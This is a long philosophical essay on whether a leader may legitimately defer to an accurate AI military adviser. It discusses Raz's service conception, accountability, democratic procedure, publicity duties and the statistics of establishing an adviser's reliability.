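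The acceptance condition is the main obstacle for a machine. A language model can write that it takes full responsibility for a verdict, but it is doubtful that it understands what it would be accepting. If the verdict proved disastrous, the government could shut the system down, which might protect the public but would hardly count as the system answering for what it had done.

One objection is that governments do not have minds or characters either. Adams replies that institutions can meet the conditions through their design. An agency can be competent because its rules let scientists shape its directives, and committed to the right reasons because a constitution and courts hold it to them. But this design works through people whom others can question, dismiss or vote out. An AI system by itself includes no such people, although it might seem able to qualify in the same way.

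A machine can, however, be part of an agency that holds authority. On Adams's view, an institution's authority belongs to the whole, which delegates it to officials who need not be personally trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a machine could exercise authority that it does not possess. A traffic light already does something like this, because drivers must stop when it turns red, but their duty to stop comes from the government's rules rather than from the light. If a cabinet allowed an AI system to issue decisions in its name, those decisions might bind people in the same way. Adams's argument does not rule this out, but it implies that the cabinet would have to accept responsibility for the decisions.

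In *The Role of Authority*, the philosopher Scott Hershovitz (2010) argues that authority belongs to roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and that to justify it we have to justify the practices in which those roles exist. On his view, being able to do what an authority does doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command. A restaurant critic might know more about sauces than the chef, for example, but could not walk into the kitchen and start giving orders.

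This explains why an accurate adviser does not automatically acquire a right to command, but it makes a weaker case against machines than Darwall's theory or Adams's conditions do. People create practices and can change them. The United Arab Emirates has already given an AI system a formal advisory role in its cabinet, and some future state might create a role with the power to decide. The idea of a role does not require that a human fill it. Anyone who wants to exclude machines would have to show, probably by appealing again to accountability, that a practice giving them that power could not be justified.

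### Whether an AI system can be an expert

An epistemic authority needs no right to command, so these arguments do not rule out an AI system being one. But epistemic authorities, as philosophers usually define them, know or understand much more than a novice does and share that knowledge or understanding by telling people things. On most accounts, current AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, so they do not know anything or tell anyone anything in the full sense.

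The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that the definition should change, rather than that we should deny that AI systems are authorities or credit them with beliefs. He argued in 2025 that people relate to these systems very much as they relate to human experts, because in both cases they know less than the source, cannot follow how it reaches its answers, and defer to it anyway. In a passage quoted by Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, he says that deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth, strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the model need not believe anything. The missile adviser would easily qualify as an authority on its own subject.

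In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue that accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the person who has it. In their view, an expert needs understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so high accuracy alone does not oblige anyone to rely on a system. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. They seem less strict about authority than about expertise, since they allow AI "weak authority in certain contexts", according to *New Publication*, an announcement by IBME, a Zurich ethics institute.

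It matters whether a source understands its subject, partly because circumstances change. An analyst who understands why fuel trucks gather at exercises might realise that a new type of missile no longer needs them. A system that had learned only the correlation might go on reporting exercises. But if a system stayed accurate through many such changes, a leader would have the main benefit of an expert's understanding, whether or not the system understood anything. Hauswald's account seems better suited to deciding whether to believe a verdict, while the virtue account better explains what the leader would lack when asking why the verdict was correct.

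Hauswald's definition may include too much, though. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would count as an epistemic authority on its age because they reliably indicate it. A defender could add that an authority must have evaluated evidence on the question, as Constantin and Grundmann's account of preemption requires. This would exclude tree rings, but arguably not calculators. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually regard calculators, clocks or maps as authorities, but trust them because of their design and calibration.

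Bell doubts there is any fact about what an epistemic authority really is. He proposes treating AI systems as if they were human sources when that helps to answer a practical question, and to stop doing so where the differences matter. To choose between two conflicting AI advisers, for example, a leader could compare their records, look for signs of bias and check which one other systems support, much as with human experts. The comparison would mislead a leader who expected an AI adviser to be careful because it had something to lose. Bell lists vulnerability to the consequences of error among the human features that AI systems lack.

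Mizrahi argues that language models are not authorities that deserve epistemic respect if they cannot take responsibility for what they produce, or if they are "bullshit machines", a philosophers' expression for sources that are indifferent to the truth. The second argument is weak against a system with a proven record, since a thermometer is equally indifferent to the truth and people are right to trust its readings. The argument from responsibility is more serious, because when people cannot check an expert's work, they often trust it on the understanding that the expert would have to answer for careless or dishonest claims.

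*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes how scientists depend on colleagues whose methods they cannot fully follow. It is widely accepted that this takes trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Scientists depend on opaque AI systems in the same way but cannot hold them to account. This does not make the systems' results less accurate, but something else, such as continued testing, has to take the place of accountability.

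The comparison between AI systems and experts is still in dispute. Boisseau argued against it in 2026, and Majszak and Sartori (2026) replied in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that Boisseau's objections miss its purpose. They argue that the comparison is meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, something that can be a scientific instrument and an expert at once. The missile adviser makes this plausible, because a government can test and recalibrate the adviser like a radar set, but the adviser also interprets the pictures, as analysts used to do.

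Much of this disagreement is about which word to use. Hauswald and his critics could agree on how often the adviser is right and that it cannot take responsibility, yet still disagree about whether to call it an authority. The label would matter more if it obliged the leader to believe the adviser. But the leader's reasons to believe it come from its record and from how well the present case fits that record, and a leader would need to examine both whether or not the adviser was called an authority.

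### If the adviser is only an instrument

If the critics are right and the adviser is an instrument, like an unusually capable radar set, a leader who follows it transfers no right to it, because it cannot hold one. This also settles some practical conflicts. Suppose the adviser reports an attack but the leader orders the army to stand down. A general who mobilises anyway, because the adviser was correct before, is disobeying orders, since the leader can command him and the adviser cannot.

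The leader cannot hand over any blame either, as Owens's account of advice implied, though other people may share it. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who let AI enhancements do some of their thinking remain fully responsible for mistakes in the finished work, but that the enhancement's designers may sometimes be responsible too. Similarly, the company that built an AI adviser or the officials who approved it could share responsibility for a faulty verdict.

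One difficulty with this position is that a human adviser can also be answerable. When an intelligence chief gives careless advice, parliament can question the chief and the leader can dismiss them. If a machine does the same work, one fewer person can answer for it. Unless a government makes an official responsible for the system's verdicts, the leader may be the only person who can answer for them, and is probably the person least able to explain them.

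Ferrario and his co-authors' idea of a hybrid expert suggests a way to reduce this problem. An analyst who had worked with the system for years and knew where it tended to fail could present its conclusions and take responsibility for them. The leader would then be deferring to a person with a very good instrument, which is a familiar situation. This would help only if the analyst used the system well, because one who merely read out its conclusions would give the leader someone to blame but no extra expertise.

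### Influence without authority

Denying that a machine has authority does not by itself limit its influence. Imagine two countries that use the same missile adviser. In one, the adviser is legally an instrument, while in the other it has the legal right to decide whether a movement is an attack. If the first country's leader always accepts its verdicts, both governments will act on the same answers in all 100 cases, including the 34 in which that leader would have judged differently. Only the first leader keeps the right to refuse, but whether an unused right amounts to control is a separate question.

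People may treat an AI system as an authority whatever philosophers conclude. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Kapania and colleagues, who found in 2022 that users in India often regarded AI judgements as correct and safe, regardless of the stakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that language models encourage this when they display their reasoning step by step, because users then see them as more human and as intellectually superior. These findings concern ordinary users. Heads of government have staff to challenge what they read, but those staff are also users and may have the same tendency.

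Great influence is not a problem in itself. Pilots in thick cloud almost always follow their instruments, and we still regard them as in command of the aircraft. But an altimeter measures one thing, which the pilot has chosen and understands. An AI adviser can also suggest which questions to ask, summarise the evidence and draft the options. Even a leader who rejects its recommendation may therefore be choosing among alternatives that the adviser determined. Calling the adviser an instrument could make this influence harder to notice if officials scrutinised only the advice of people.

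The label also does not stop officials from obeying the system. If a ministry's staff believed they had a duty to follow its recommendations, and did so, the system would have something very close to de facto authority. On Darwall's and Adams's accounts that authority could not be legitimate, but the reservists would receive the same orders. To find out whether this was happening, a government would have to look at what its officials did when the leader and the system disagreed.

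## The view that an office-holder must make the decision

Even if the adviser is only an instrument, leaders could still let it determine every order they give. The democratic objection is that leaders' right to decide comes from how they won office and how they use its powers, and that a better judge does not acquire this right by being better. Unlike Darwall's theory of accountability, this objection does not depend on the adviser being a machine, and it would apply equally to a brilliant, unelected human adviser.

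### Deciding together and deciding well

Raz's theory of legitimacy is substantive because he judges authorities by whether people do better by following their directives. In a procedural theory, legitimacy depends instead on how an authority reaches its directives, such as whether it decides fairly and in public. Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis leaves out most of what makes a democratic government legitimate because it ignores procedure.

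He thinks the thesis works well for some authorities. Patients do not mind whether their doctor read the medical literature or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is the best one. But people do mind how governments decide. If an electoral system left part of the population without a voice, most of us would think the government less legitimate, even if it passed good laws. We also object to decisions made behind closed doors, sometimes while admitting that an open meeting would have reached a worse one.

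Hershovitz gives several reasons for caring about how governments make decisions. Governments organise so much of people's lives that taking part in government is a way for people to run their own lives. On moral questions, nobody is generally better placed than anyone else to find the truth, so treating people as equals means letting them decide as equals. People who have no say may also become alienated, even if assured that the decisions are good. He concludes that making decisions together can be more important than getting them right, so passing Raz's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to be legitimate. He accepts a limit to this, because a fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that made people want it.

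Rondel (2012) raises a related objection in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*. Suppose a government could find the right policies through highly accurate anonymous polling, and an elected parliament would have chosen exactly the same ones. Rondel argues that the service conception cannot explain why parliament's decisions would have more authority. It makes democracy look like a stopgap, which citizens could justifiably abolish once more competent rulers were available. He also points to the many citizens who have never voted for a winning party. In their view, the system has produced the wrong result every time. If they still regard its decisions as binding, it is probably because they had a fair and equal say, not because they think it usually gets things right.

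These are good arguments against replacing a leader with an adviser. It is less clear that they count against a leader who defers to one, since that leader did win a fair election. But Hershovitz remarks that citizens hand decisions to representatives partly because they expect them to do the study and consideration that citizens have no time for. A leader who signs the adviser's verdicts without examining anything has not done that work, while one who studies the adviser's record and concludes that it interprets satellite pictures better arguably has. Hershovitz also warns against underestimating how much people want experts to make decisions.

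### Raz's defence of democracy

Raz thought democracy was justified by what it does for people. In a passage that Rondel quotes, he asked why voters should agonise over the rights and wrongs of an issue if all that counts is the preference they express. Someone who votes to abolish capital punishment does so because they think it is wrong, even though the vote counts because they cast it. Raz took this to show that democratic procedures are meant to promote sound decisions. This supports the case for letting a leader defer, because citizens who try to get the answer right when they vote almost certainly also care whether their leader gets it right.

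Raz wrote that participation is valuable in itself and may justify putting up with somewhat worse results. In 2006 he also addressed the belief that people have a duty to obey anyone a majority elects. If they do have this duty, he wrote, that only shows that the elected government meets the conditions of the service conception. Citizens would already have a reason to respect the election, and would act on that reason by obeying the winner.

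Hershovitz had rejected this kind of reply three years earlier. If any reason for respecting a procedure can count under the thesis, then the thesis will fit whichever theory of legitimacy turns out to be true, and so it cannot compete with any of them. The reply also changes the test for a directive about prescription drugs, which is supposed to be whether people would make better choices about drugs by following it, not whether they would be making those choices in the proper way. And Raz did not use this reply where it would have been easiest, to argue that people always do worse when the government picks their careers because choosing for oneself is so important. He left such choices to the separate independence condition.

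Raz's reply therefore cannot settle the leader's case, though this does not refute what he wrote in 2006, because a thesis can be empty without being false. If citizens have a reason to respect the decisions of the person they elected, we still need to know whether that reason covers decisions in which the leader simply adopted the adviser's view. The thesis, stretched in this way, is compatible with either answer.

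### Respecting a decision because of whose it is

Most discussions of authority are about officials giving orders to citizens. *Authority for Officials* (Waldron 2003) is about authority between officials and between institutions. It discusses the principle of institutional settlement, which holds that officials should accept what the proper body has duly decided until someone duly changes it.

This principle gives one official a reason to respect another's decision regardless of which of them knows more. Suppose a finance minister who used to be an epidemiologist disagrees with the health minister's decision to close schools. The finance minister may well be right. But the cabinet gave the decision to one minister because ministers were likely to disagree about it, and no decision would last if each minister complied only when they agreed with it. The finance minister can argue for reopening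 the schools at the next meeting, but in the meantime should release the money the closure requires.

Waldron makes a similar case for legislation in a book that Hershovitz quotes. People often need a common decision while disagreeing about what it should be. He argues that once a legislature has voted, its law deserves respect whatever its merits, because it "stands for the time being in the name of the whole community". Opponents may campaign to repeal the law, but should not immediately look for ways around it.

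In the missile example, this explains why ministers should carry out the leader's order even if the leader has rejected the verdict of a better judge. It does not follow that the leader must reject or ignore the verdict. But leaders, like ministers, must respect a settlement about who decides. If the law gives the president the decision to mobilise, a president who ordered that the adviser's verdicts trigger mobilisation automatically would be changing the law without the power to do so. A president who considered each verdict and happened to agree with all of them would not be changing the law.

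### Acceptance, accuracy and entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that writers throughout the literature on automated decisions mistake other good qualities of a decision-maker for a right to decide. Some treat legitimacy as public acceptance, and others as accuracy, expertise, efficiency or fairness.

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) comes close to the first mistake. He distinguishes being legitimate from seeming legitimate to the public, but then treats public perception as the critical question. Stone and Mittelstadt object that people who call a use of power illegitimate are not reporting other people's opinions. The public can also be wrong, as it was about Enron before its misconduct came out. They think such errors are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning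 what they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep the details secret. A poll showing that most citizens trusted the missile adviser would therefore not show that a leader was entitled to follow it.

Research on public attitudes can still help show what people value. Engel describes an experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. Participants were willing to pay for more influence over who received the money, and they complied better with the tax when they had more influence. Most also believed, correctly, that other participants would choose organisations they found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the outcome they preferred, rather than because they valued the procedure itself. That is closer to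 Raz's view of democracy than to Hershovitz's, though choosing a charity is very different from choosing a government.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue, much as Himma does, that having better judgement does not give someone the right to decide. For example, an excellent investment record would not entitle you to manage the finances of a friend who is bad with money.

However, the friend could ask you to manage the money, so the example does not rule out leaders choosing to defer. The democratic objection also needs the premise that leaders' decisions are not their private affairs. A leader is more like a guardian who looks after a child's savings. Guardians may take an expert's advice about shares, and may even be negligent if they don't. But they should not let the expert take over as guardian, even if the expert would earn very good returns.

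### What those who govern have to explain

Citizens can hold a leader to the terms of the office only if they can find out what the leader is doing. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes publicity a condition of legitimate power, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

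Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent is dubious if people do not know what they are consenting to, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know whether it is still in force. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The constable is telling the truth about being appointed but has no way to show it. Lazar thinks the town has tried and failed to give its constables authority.

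On this view, those who govern must be able to explain their decisions, and AI systems can make this difficult. Their owners may keep them secret, they may be too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, and they may rely on patterns that even experts cannot interpret. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. It emerged only during a later lawsuit that the system was averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

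Lazar also thinks citizens need some access to the reasons of those who act in their name. He imagines a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks a community is similarly less self-governing if it makes collective decisions through opaque processes.

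Unlike a horoscope, the missile adviser has a record that gives leaders good reason to rely on it. It is more like a medical treatment that works although nobody knows why, which most patients would prefer to a less effective treatment that doctors could explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests align with theirs. Governments that use AI often cannot offer such tests or such grounds for trust. Sometimes they cannot find out whether a prediction was right. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

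The same problem affects the missile adviser. If a leader raises the alert and no attack comes, the rival may have been conducting an exercise, or the alert may have deterred an attack. A real government would therefore have trouble measuring the adviser's accuracy from crises in which it had acted on the adviser's verdicts.

A different publicity argument concerns the reasons for particular decisions. *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (Erman and Furendal, 2023) cites Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, who hold that the opacity of machine learning undermines the publicity that legitimate authority requires. The argument is about the officials and courts that apply the law, which have authority because they carry out what a democratic lawmaker decided. Their decisions should therefore serve the lawmaker's ends and rest on reasons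 that connect each case to those ends, and citizens should be able to find out those reasons.

A machine-learning system can fail this test even when it is accurate. The police may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she drives a sports car and sports-car drivers often speed. The second reason is about people who resemble her, not anything she did. If the system is also opaque, she may never learn that this was why she was fined.

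### Which decisions can go to an AI system

Erman and Furendal use a chain of legitimacy to decide how much a government may hand over to AI. Citizens directly authorise some bodies, such as an elected parliament, to set society's goals. Those bodies can then mandate others, such as a benefits agency, to work out the details. Erman and Furendal see no objection in principle to a mandated body using AI on a defined set of issues within an existing legal framework, and they think an AI system might even become a mandated body itself. But they don't think AI could legitimately replace the bodies that citizens authorise, even if it made better decisions, because the people who have to live under the rules should set the goals together. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they similarly conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to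 AI would harm political legitimacy.

Some legal systems already have such a chain. According to Engel, German constitutional law requires that officials who exercise sovereign powers owe their appointment, through the government, to parliament. It allows exceptions if they can be justified, for example by a private body's superior expertise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that American administrative law also limits what expert agencies may do, even where they are more capable than Congress and the courts.

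Classifying a missile movement falls on the mandated side of Erman and Furendal's distinction, because the question is narrow and a legislature could regulate how the adviser answers it. Whether the country should risk a war to protect an ally falls on the other side. Raising the alert is harder to place because, although it is an executive decision, it forces reservists to leave their jobs and could start a war nobody voted for.

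*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the chain of authorisation must end in a human, however good a system's outputs are, and describes deference in governing decisions as "delegation by another name". Equating deference with delegation seems too strong as a general rule, since leaders routinely defer to lawyers about treaties and to engineers about reactors without handing over their offices. A leader who follows an AI adviser and answers for the order could also meet the requirement about authorisation, if it is just that the chain end in a human who bears responsibility.

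### A leader who promised to follow the advice

The best reply to the democratic objection accepts that a leader's right to decide comes from the citizens, and adds that citizens can presumably authorise a leader to defer. For example, a candidate might promise to follow the missile adviser on whether a movement is an attack, except in a few stated circumstances. The candidate publishes the adviser's record, explains why its judgement is better than a politician's guess, and wins. This leader does what the voters chose by following the adviser, and would break a promise to them by overruling it on a hunch.

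Such a leader cannot explain how the adviser interpreted the pictures, but can explain why they relied on it. This is a second-order explanation, which gives reasons for trusting a source rather than the reasons behind its verdict. Slater holds that a community can authorise a decision, perhaps by a vote, without losing its autonomy, even when AI helps to make policy, provided the decision can be explained to the community. Whether a second-order explanation is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

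It would satisfy much of what Lazar asks for. He does not require a technical account of how a model works, and he accepts that governments can often explain a decision system as a whole instead of each decision. Military secrecy would not excuse or prevent an explanation either, since he suggests that armed forces explain their use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting. But he would want more than a record of accuracy. The leader should be able to show what data the developers trained the adviser on, whether it relies on relevant features, and whether a trivial change in the pictures would reverse its verdict.

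The argument from accessible reasons is also compatible with the promise. On this argument, an opaque system can be legitimate if the institutions around it are public and give reasons, including reasons for adopting the system. But the bodies that hear citizens' appeals must not themselves rely on machine learning. If reservists challenged a needless mobilisation, for example, the reviewers would have to be able to judge the decision without asking an AI system.

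Erman and Furendal consider whether people could authorise an AI system in advance to make decisions for them, as they authorise members of parliament. They reject this because it assumes that the political agenda is already set, when citizens ought to set it together. This is a reasonable objection to electing an AI system, but a much weaker one to promising to follow an AI system on a single question of fact, because such a promise leaves the agenda with citizens and the people they elect.

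Stone and Mittelstadt give the promise the most support. They point out that legislatures let insurance companies set premiums within legal limits. They think elected bodies could authorise automated systems in the same way and leave the technical decisions to experts. For this to work, citizens need roughly equal influence, which requires fair elections, clear proposals, an informed electorate and ways to contest decisions. The companies that design the systems may need authorisation too. If a developer decides how cautious the adviser should be, it gains some power over whether the country mobilises, and voting for the leader does not obviously authorise that. Erman's *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy* raises a similar concern about public administration, where automation moves discretion from the officials who deal with citizens to the people who design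 the systems.

An election is a rather imprecise way to authorise a leader to defer to an AI adviser. Someone who voted for the candidate because of a tax plan may have no view about the adviser, or may dislike it. A separate vote in parliament would be clearer. The authorisation also has to stay current, as Lazar's comparison with consent implies. If the developer replaces the model two years into the leader's term, the voters have approved a system that is no longer in use. The government should then have to report the change and, if it is large, seek authorisation again.

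Citizens' grounds for complaint also depend on what the leader told them. If a candidate campaigned on thirty years of military experience and then secretly followed an AI adviser on every decision, voters could fairly say that the leader had deceived them, even if the decisions were better as a result. Most leaders will have said nothing about whether they would defer to one, so the ordinary expectations of the office apply. People generally expect a leader to listen to intelligence analysts but also to question them.

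### When the system only advises

Most of this literature is about systems that make or shape decisions about individual citizens, such as who gets bail, benefits or a visa. Some of the objections are weaker when a system advises a leader about events abroad. The sports-car example is persuasive because a driver has a right to be judged by the police on what she did. No such right prevents a leader from concluding that a missile launcher is on exercise because it is moving as launchers did in past exercises. The objection would apply again if the government asked the adviser which of its own citizens were likely to help the enemy.

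It also matters which step the adviser takes over. Nobody expects a police officer to explain how they recognised a driver from a licence photograph, so citizens lose no explanation if a camera does it instead. But intelligence analysts are normally expected to explain why a movement looks like an exercise. If the adviser replaces them and gives only a verdict, parliament can no longer ask to see their reasons. A government could avoid much of this loss by having analysts write their own assessment of each important verdict, though this would take extra time in a crisis.

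The duty to explain falls on the leader who gives the order. If the leader stands down the army and an attack follows, parliament will want to know why they believed the adviser and why they accepted the remaining risk of an attack. The adviser's record helps answer only the first question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimation that no technical system can supply, but that AI could set out the options and identify who would gain or lose from each. Such advice would help a leader explain the order, but the leader would still have to defend the choice.

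## Whether a leader can know that the adviser is more reliable

A leader who defends an order by citing the adviser's record needs good reason to believe that record. In the missile example, the adviser is assumed to classify movements correctly 90% of the time and the leader 70%. A real leader would have to establish both figures, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide much of a record. Philosophers also disagree about whether an authority can bind people who have no way of recognising it.

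### Why Raz thought authority must be knowable

Raz included the knowability condition because people who cannot tell who has authority will follow the right body only by luck. Relying on luck can leave them worse off than judging for themselves.

Suppose a leader who decides alone is right 70% of the time. Three companies sell missile advisers. One product is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 50% of the time, but the leader cannot tell which is which. If the leader picks one at random and follows it, they can expect to be right about 63% of the time. The leader therefore does better deciding alone, even though one of the advisers is more reliable than they are.

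In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz allows people to rely partly on testimony when they judge an authority, as they do for most of their beliefs. A leader could therefore rely on a report from an agency that had tested the adviser, if the leader had good reason to trust the agency, and would not need to audit the adviser personally. But the inquiry into the adviser has to match the importance of the matter. For a question of war it would have to be very thorough, and the government would need to do nearly all of it before a crisis began.

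The knowability condition is about practical authority, which the adviser lacks, but the same reasoning applies to advisers because a leader cannot reliably benefit from an expert they cannot identify. The condition also applies to the government's authority over citizens. If a government keeps its adviser secret, citizens cannot know why its orders have become more reliable, or perhaps even that they have. On Raz's account, an improvement that citizens had no way to discover could not give the government authority it had previously lacked.

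### Whether people must believe in the authority

Kirby holds that Raz must choose between self-reliance, which requires people to believe that an authority is legitimate, and perfectionist government, which has authority even over people who do not believe it is legitimate. Giving up the government's authority over disbelievers would have been a real loss for Raz, who mentioned Nazis and religious extremists as people the rest of us need a government to control.

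Kirby considers several ways Raz could avoid this problem. Raz could require only that people would accept the authority after looking into it, but on questions such as abortion, long inquiry on all sides has only entrenched disagreement. He could instead require that people of normal capacities be able to see that the authority is justified. If "normal" means average, a government with true beliefs loses its authority whenever most people are mistaken. If it means capable of reaching the right answer, the requirement excludes almost nothing, because it could be met even if no actual citizen had that capacity.

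Alternatively, the government might have authority only over those who accept it, and merely a right to coerce everyone else. Oddly, a thief who sincerely rejected the state would then not be bound by its laws, so he could not break them. The state could restrain him but not, strictly speaking, punish him.

The dilemma is less serious for a missile adviser. Kirby's hard cases are disagreements about how to live, which inquiry often fails to settle. A proper inquiry could in principle establish whether the adviser has been right more often than the leader, because that is a factual question.

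A leader's duty to defer more plausibly depends on what he could find out about the adviser's reliability than on what he actually believes about it. Suppose a president has seen sound tests of the adviser but refuses to believe them because he is sure that no machine could understand a general. If the duty depended on his actual beliefs, he could escape it by being stubborn. On the more plausible view, his beliefs would matter only to whether he could call himself self-reliant in deferring.

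### Doubts that anyone can meet the condition

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions.

Placani argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives people a reason only to treat an authority as legitimate, whereas his knowability condition requires them to believe that it is. Philosophers call treating something as true "acceptance", and a person can accept a claim without believing it or believe it without accepting it. In an example of Michael Bratman's that Placani cites, someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but will not rely on it until they have checked, because so much depends on it. People can also act on an assumption that they do not believe, as scientists sometimes do with a theory.

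Raz could reply that meeting the conditions is what makes an authority legitimate, so someone who accepts his theory and knows that an authority meets them has reason to believe that it is legitimate. Placani notes that Raz did not think the conditions were always sufficient, so the reply does not cover every case. Her objection has less force against an adviser, because the claim that the adviser is more accurate than the leader is factual, and a record of correct verdicts is evidence for it. But the ladder is still a useful comparison, because a leader might believe that the adviser is right 90% of the time and still reasonably want more checks before relying on it in a decision about war.

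Another doubt concerns the independence condition, which is met only when acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Sometimes there may be no common scale for comparing the two. Placani points out that Raz conceded this and accepted the uncomfortable result that it is then undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority. If accuracy and a leader's personal judgement about going to war are incomparable in this way, testing could show exactly how accurate the adviser is without settling whether the leader should defer.

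Placani's remaining doubt is that people may be unable to tell whether an authority helps them act in accordance with "right reason", because Raz never fully explains what that means. For example, if a yacht club's board banned inflatable toys from the marina, a member who had set aside her own view of the toys might never learn whether the ban was right. This is a serious problem for judging whether a leader was right to raise an alert, but a less serious one for the question of whether the missiles were on exercise, which has a correct answer even if the government never discovers it.

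Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, rejects the assumption that people must be able to know whether power is legitimate. He argues that injustice can destroy legitimacy and is sometimes impossible for ordinary people to detect. A government might seem legitimate to every citizen while secretly imprisoning innocent people. If Brinkmann is right, Raz's condition is false as a general claim about legitimacy. But a leader would have to choose an adviser on the basis of evidence anyway, so it would still matter what evidence could be enough.

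### How many cases a leader would need

Suppose an adviser has judged n past cases and got all of them right. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a fallible adviser can have a good run. If it errs with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which

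(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is good once n is more than about 30. The result is a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

| Cases, all judged correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that an adviser errs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 cases without a mistake. If the adviser makes one mistake in those 300, the upper bound on its error rate rises to 1.6%, and it would need about 470 cases in total, with no further mistakes, to bring that bound back below 1%.

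Showing that the adviser is better than the leader is much easier. If the leader is known to be wrong 30% of the time, nine correct verdicts in a row from the adviser are enough. An adviser with a 10% error rate would get nine in a row only 39% of the time, so a fairer test would compare the two on the same cases and count who was right when they disagreed. With the figures from the missile example and independent errors, about 50 cases would probably be enough.

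The normal justification thesis requires only this comparison, so a leader could satisfy it long before knowing that the adviser was safe to rely on. A leader deciding whether to stand down nuclear forces, for example, also needs to know roughly how often the adviser misses an attack.

A government can measure how often the adviser misses attacks only from cases where an attack followed, however many exercises the adviser has identified correctly. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks, the government would need records of about 300 attacks, all of which the adviser had recognised. If one military movement in a hundred came before an attack, that would require records of about 30,000 movements.

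The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred satellite pictures from ten exercises are closer to ten cases than to 300, because whatever made the adviser right about one picture of an exercise probably made it right about the others. Ten cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

A perfect test record is also weaker evidence of reliability if the developer picked it as the best of several. A version of the adviser with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting 299 out of 299 cases right. If a developer tested 20 such versions and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a perfect score. A buyer who sees only that score should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, or test the chosen one again on new cases.

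### What counts as a comparable case

No government has 300 nuclear crises, let alone 300 nuclear attacks, to test an adviser on. It has to use cases that resemble the present one in some respects and hope that the differences do not affect the adviser's reliability.

Routine missile movements are the most obvious source of evidence about the adviser's reliability. There are many of them, and the government often learns afterwards what they were. But the rival may have little reason to hide an exercise in an ordinary month, whereas in a crisis it may be working hard to disguise an attack as an exercise. An adviser could have an excellent record on routine movements because nobody had been trying to fool it.

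Historical crises are more realistic tests, but a language model has probably been trained on accounts of them. Asked in 2026 whether the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962, it could answer from memory without any skill at forecasting. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites Paleka and colleagues, who identify leaks of this kind as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably reproduce real ignorance. Changing the names and places might help, though a model may still recognise a famous crisis.

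That leaves simulated crises and forecasts of future events. Forecasts have clear right answers that no model can have memorised, but few are about anything like a nuclear alert. A simulation can depict a nuclear alert, but there is no right answer to judge the adviser against. Researchers have produced much evidence of both kinds this year, and it supports different conclusions.

### AI against expert human forecasters

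AI forecasting improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026. As recently as March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cited a 2024 finding from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that language models forecast substantially worse than expert humans. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the same benchmark. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

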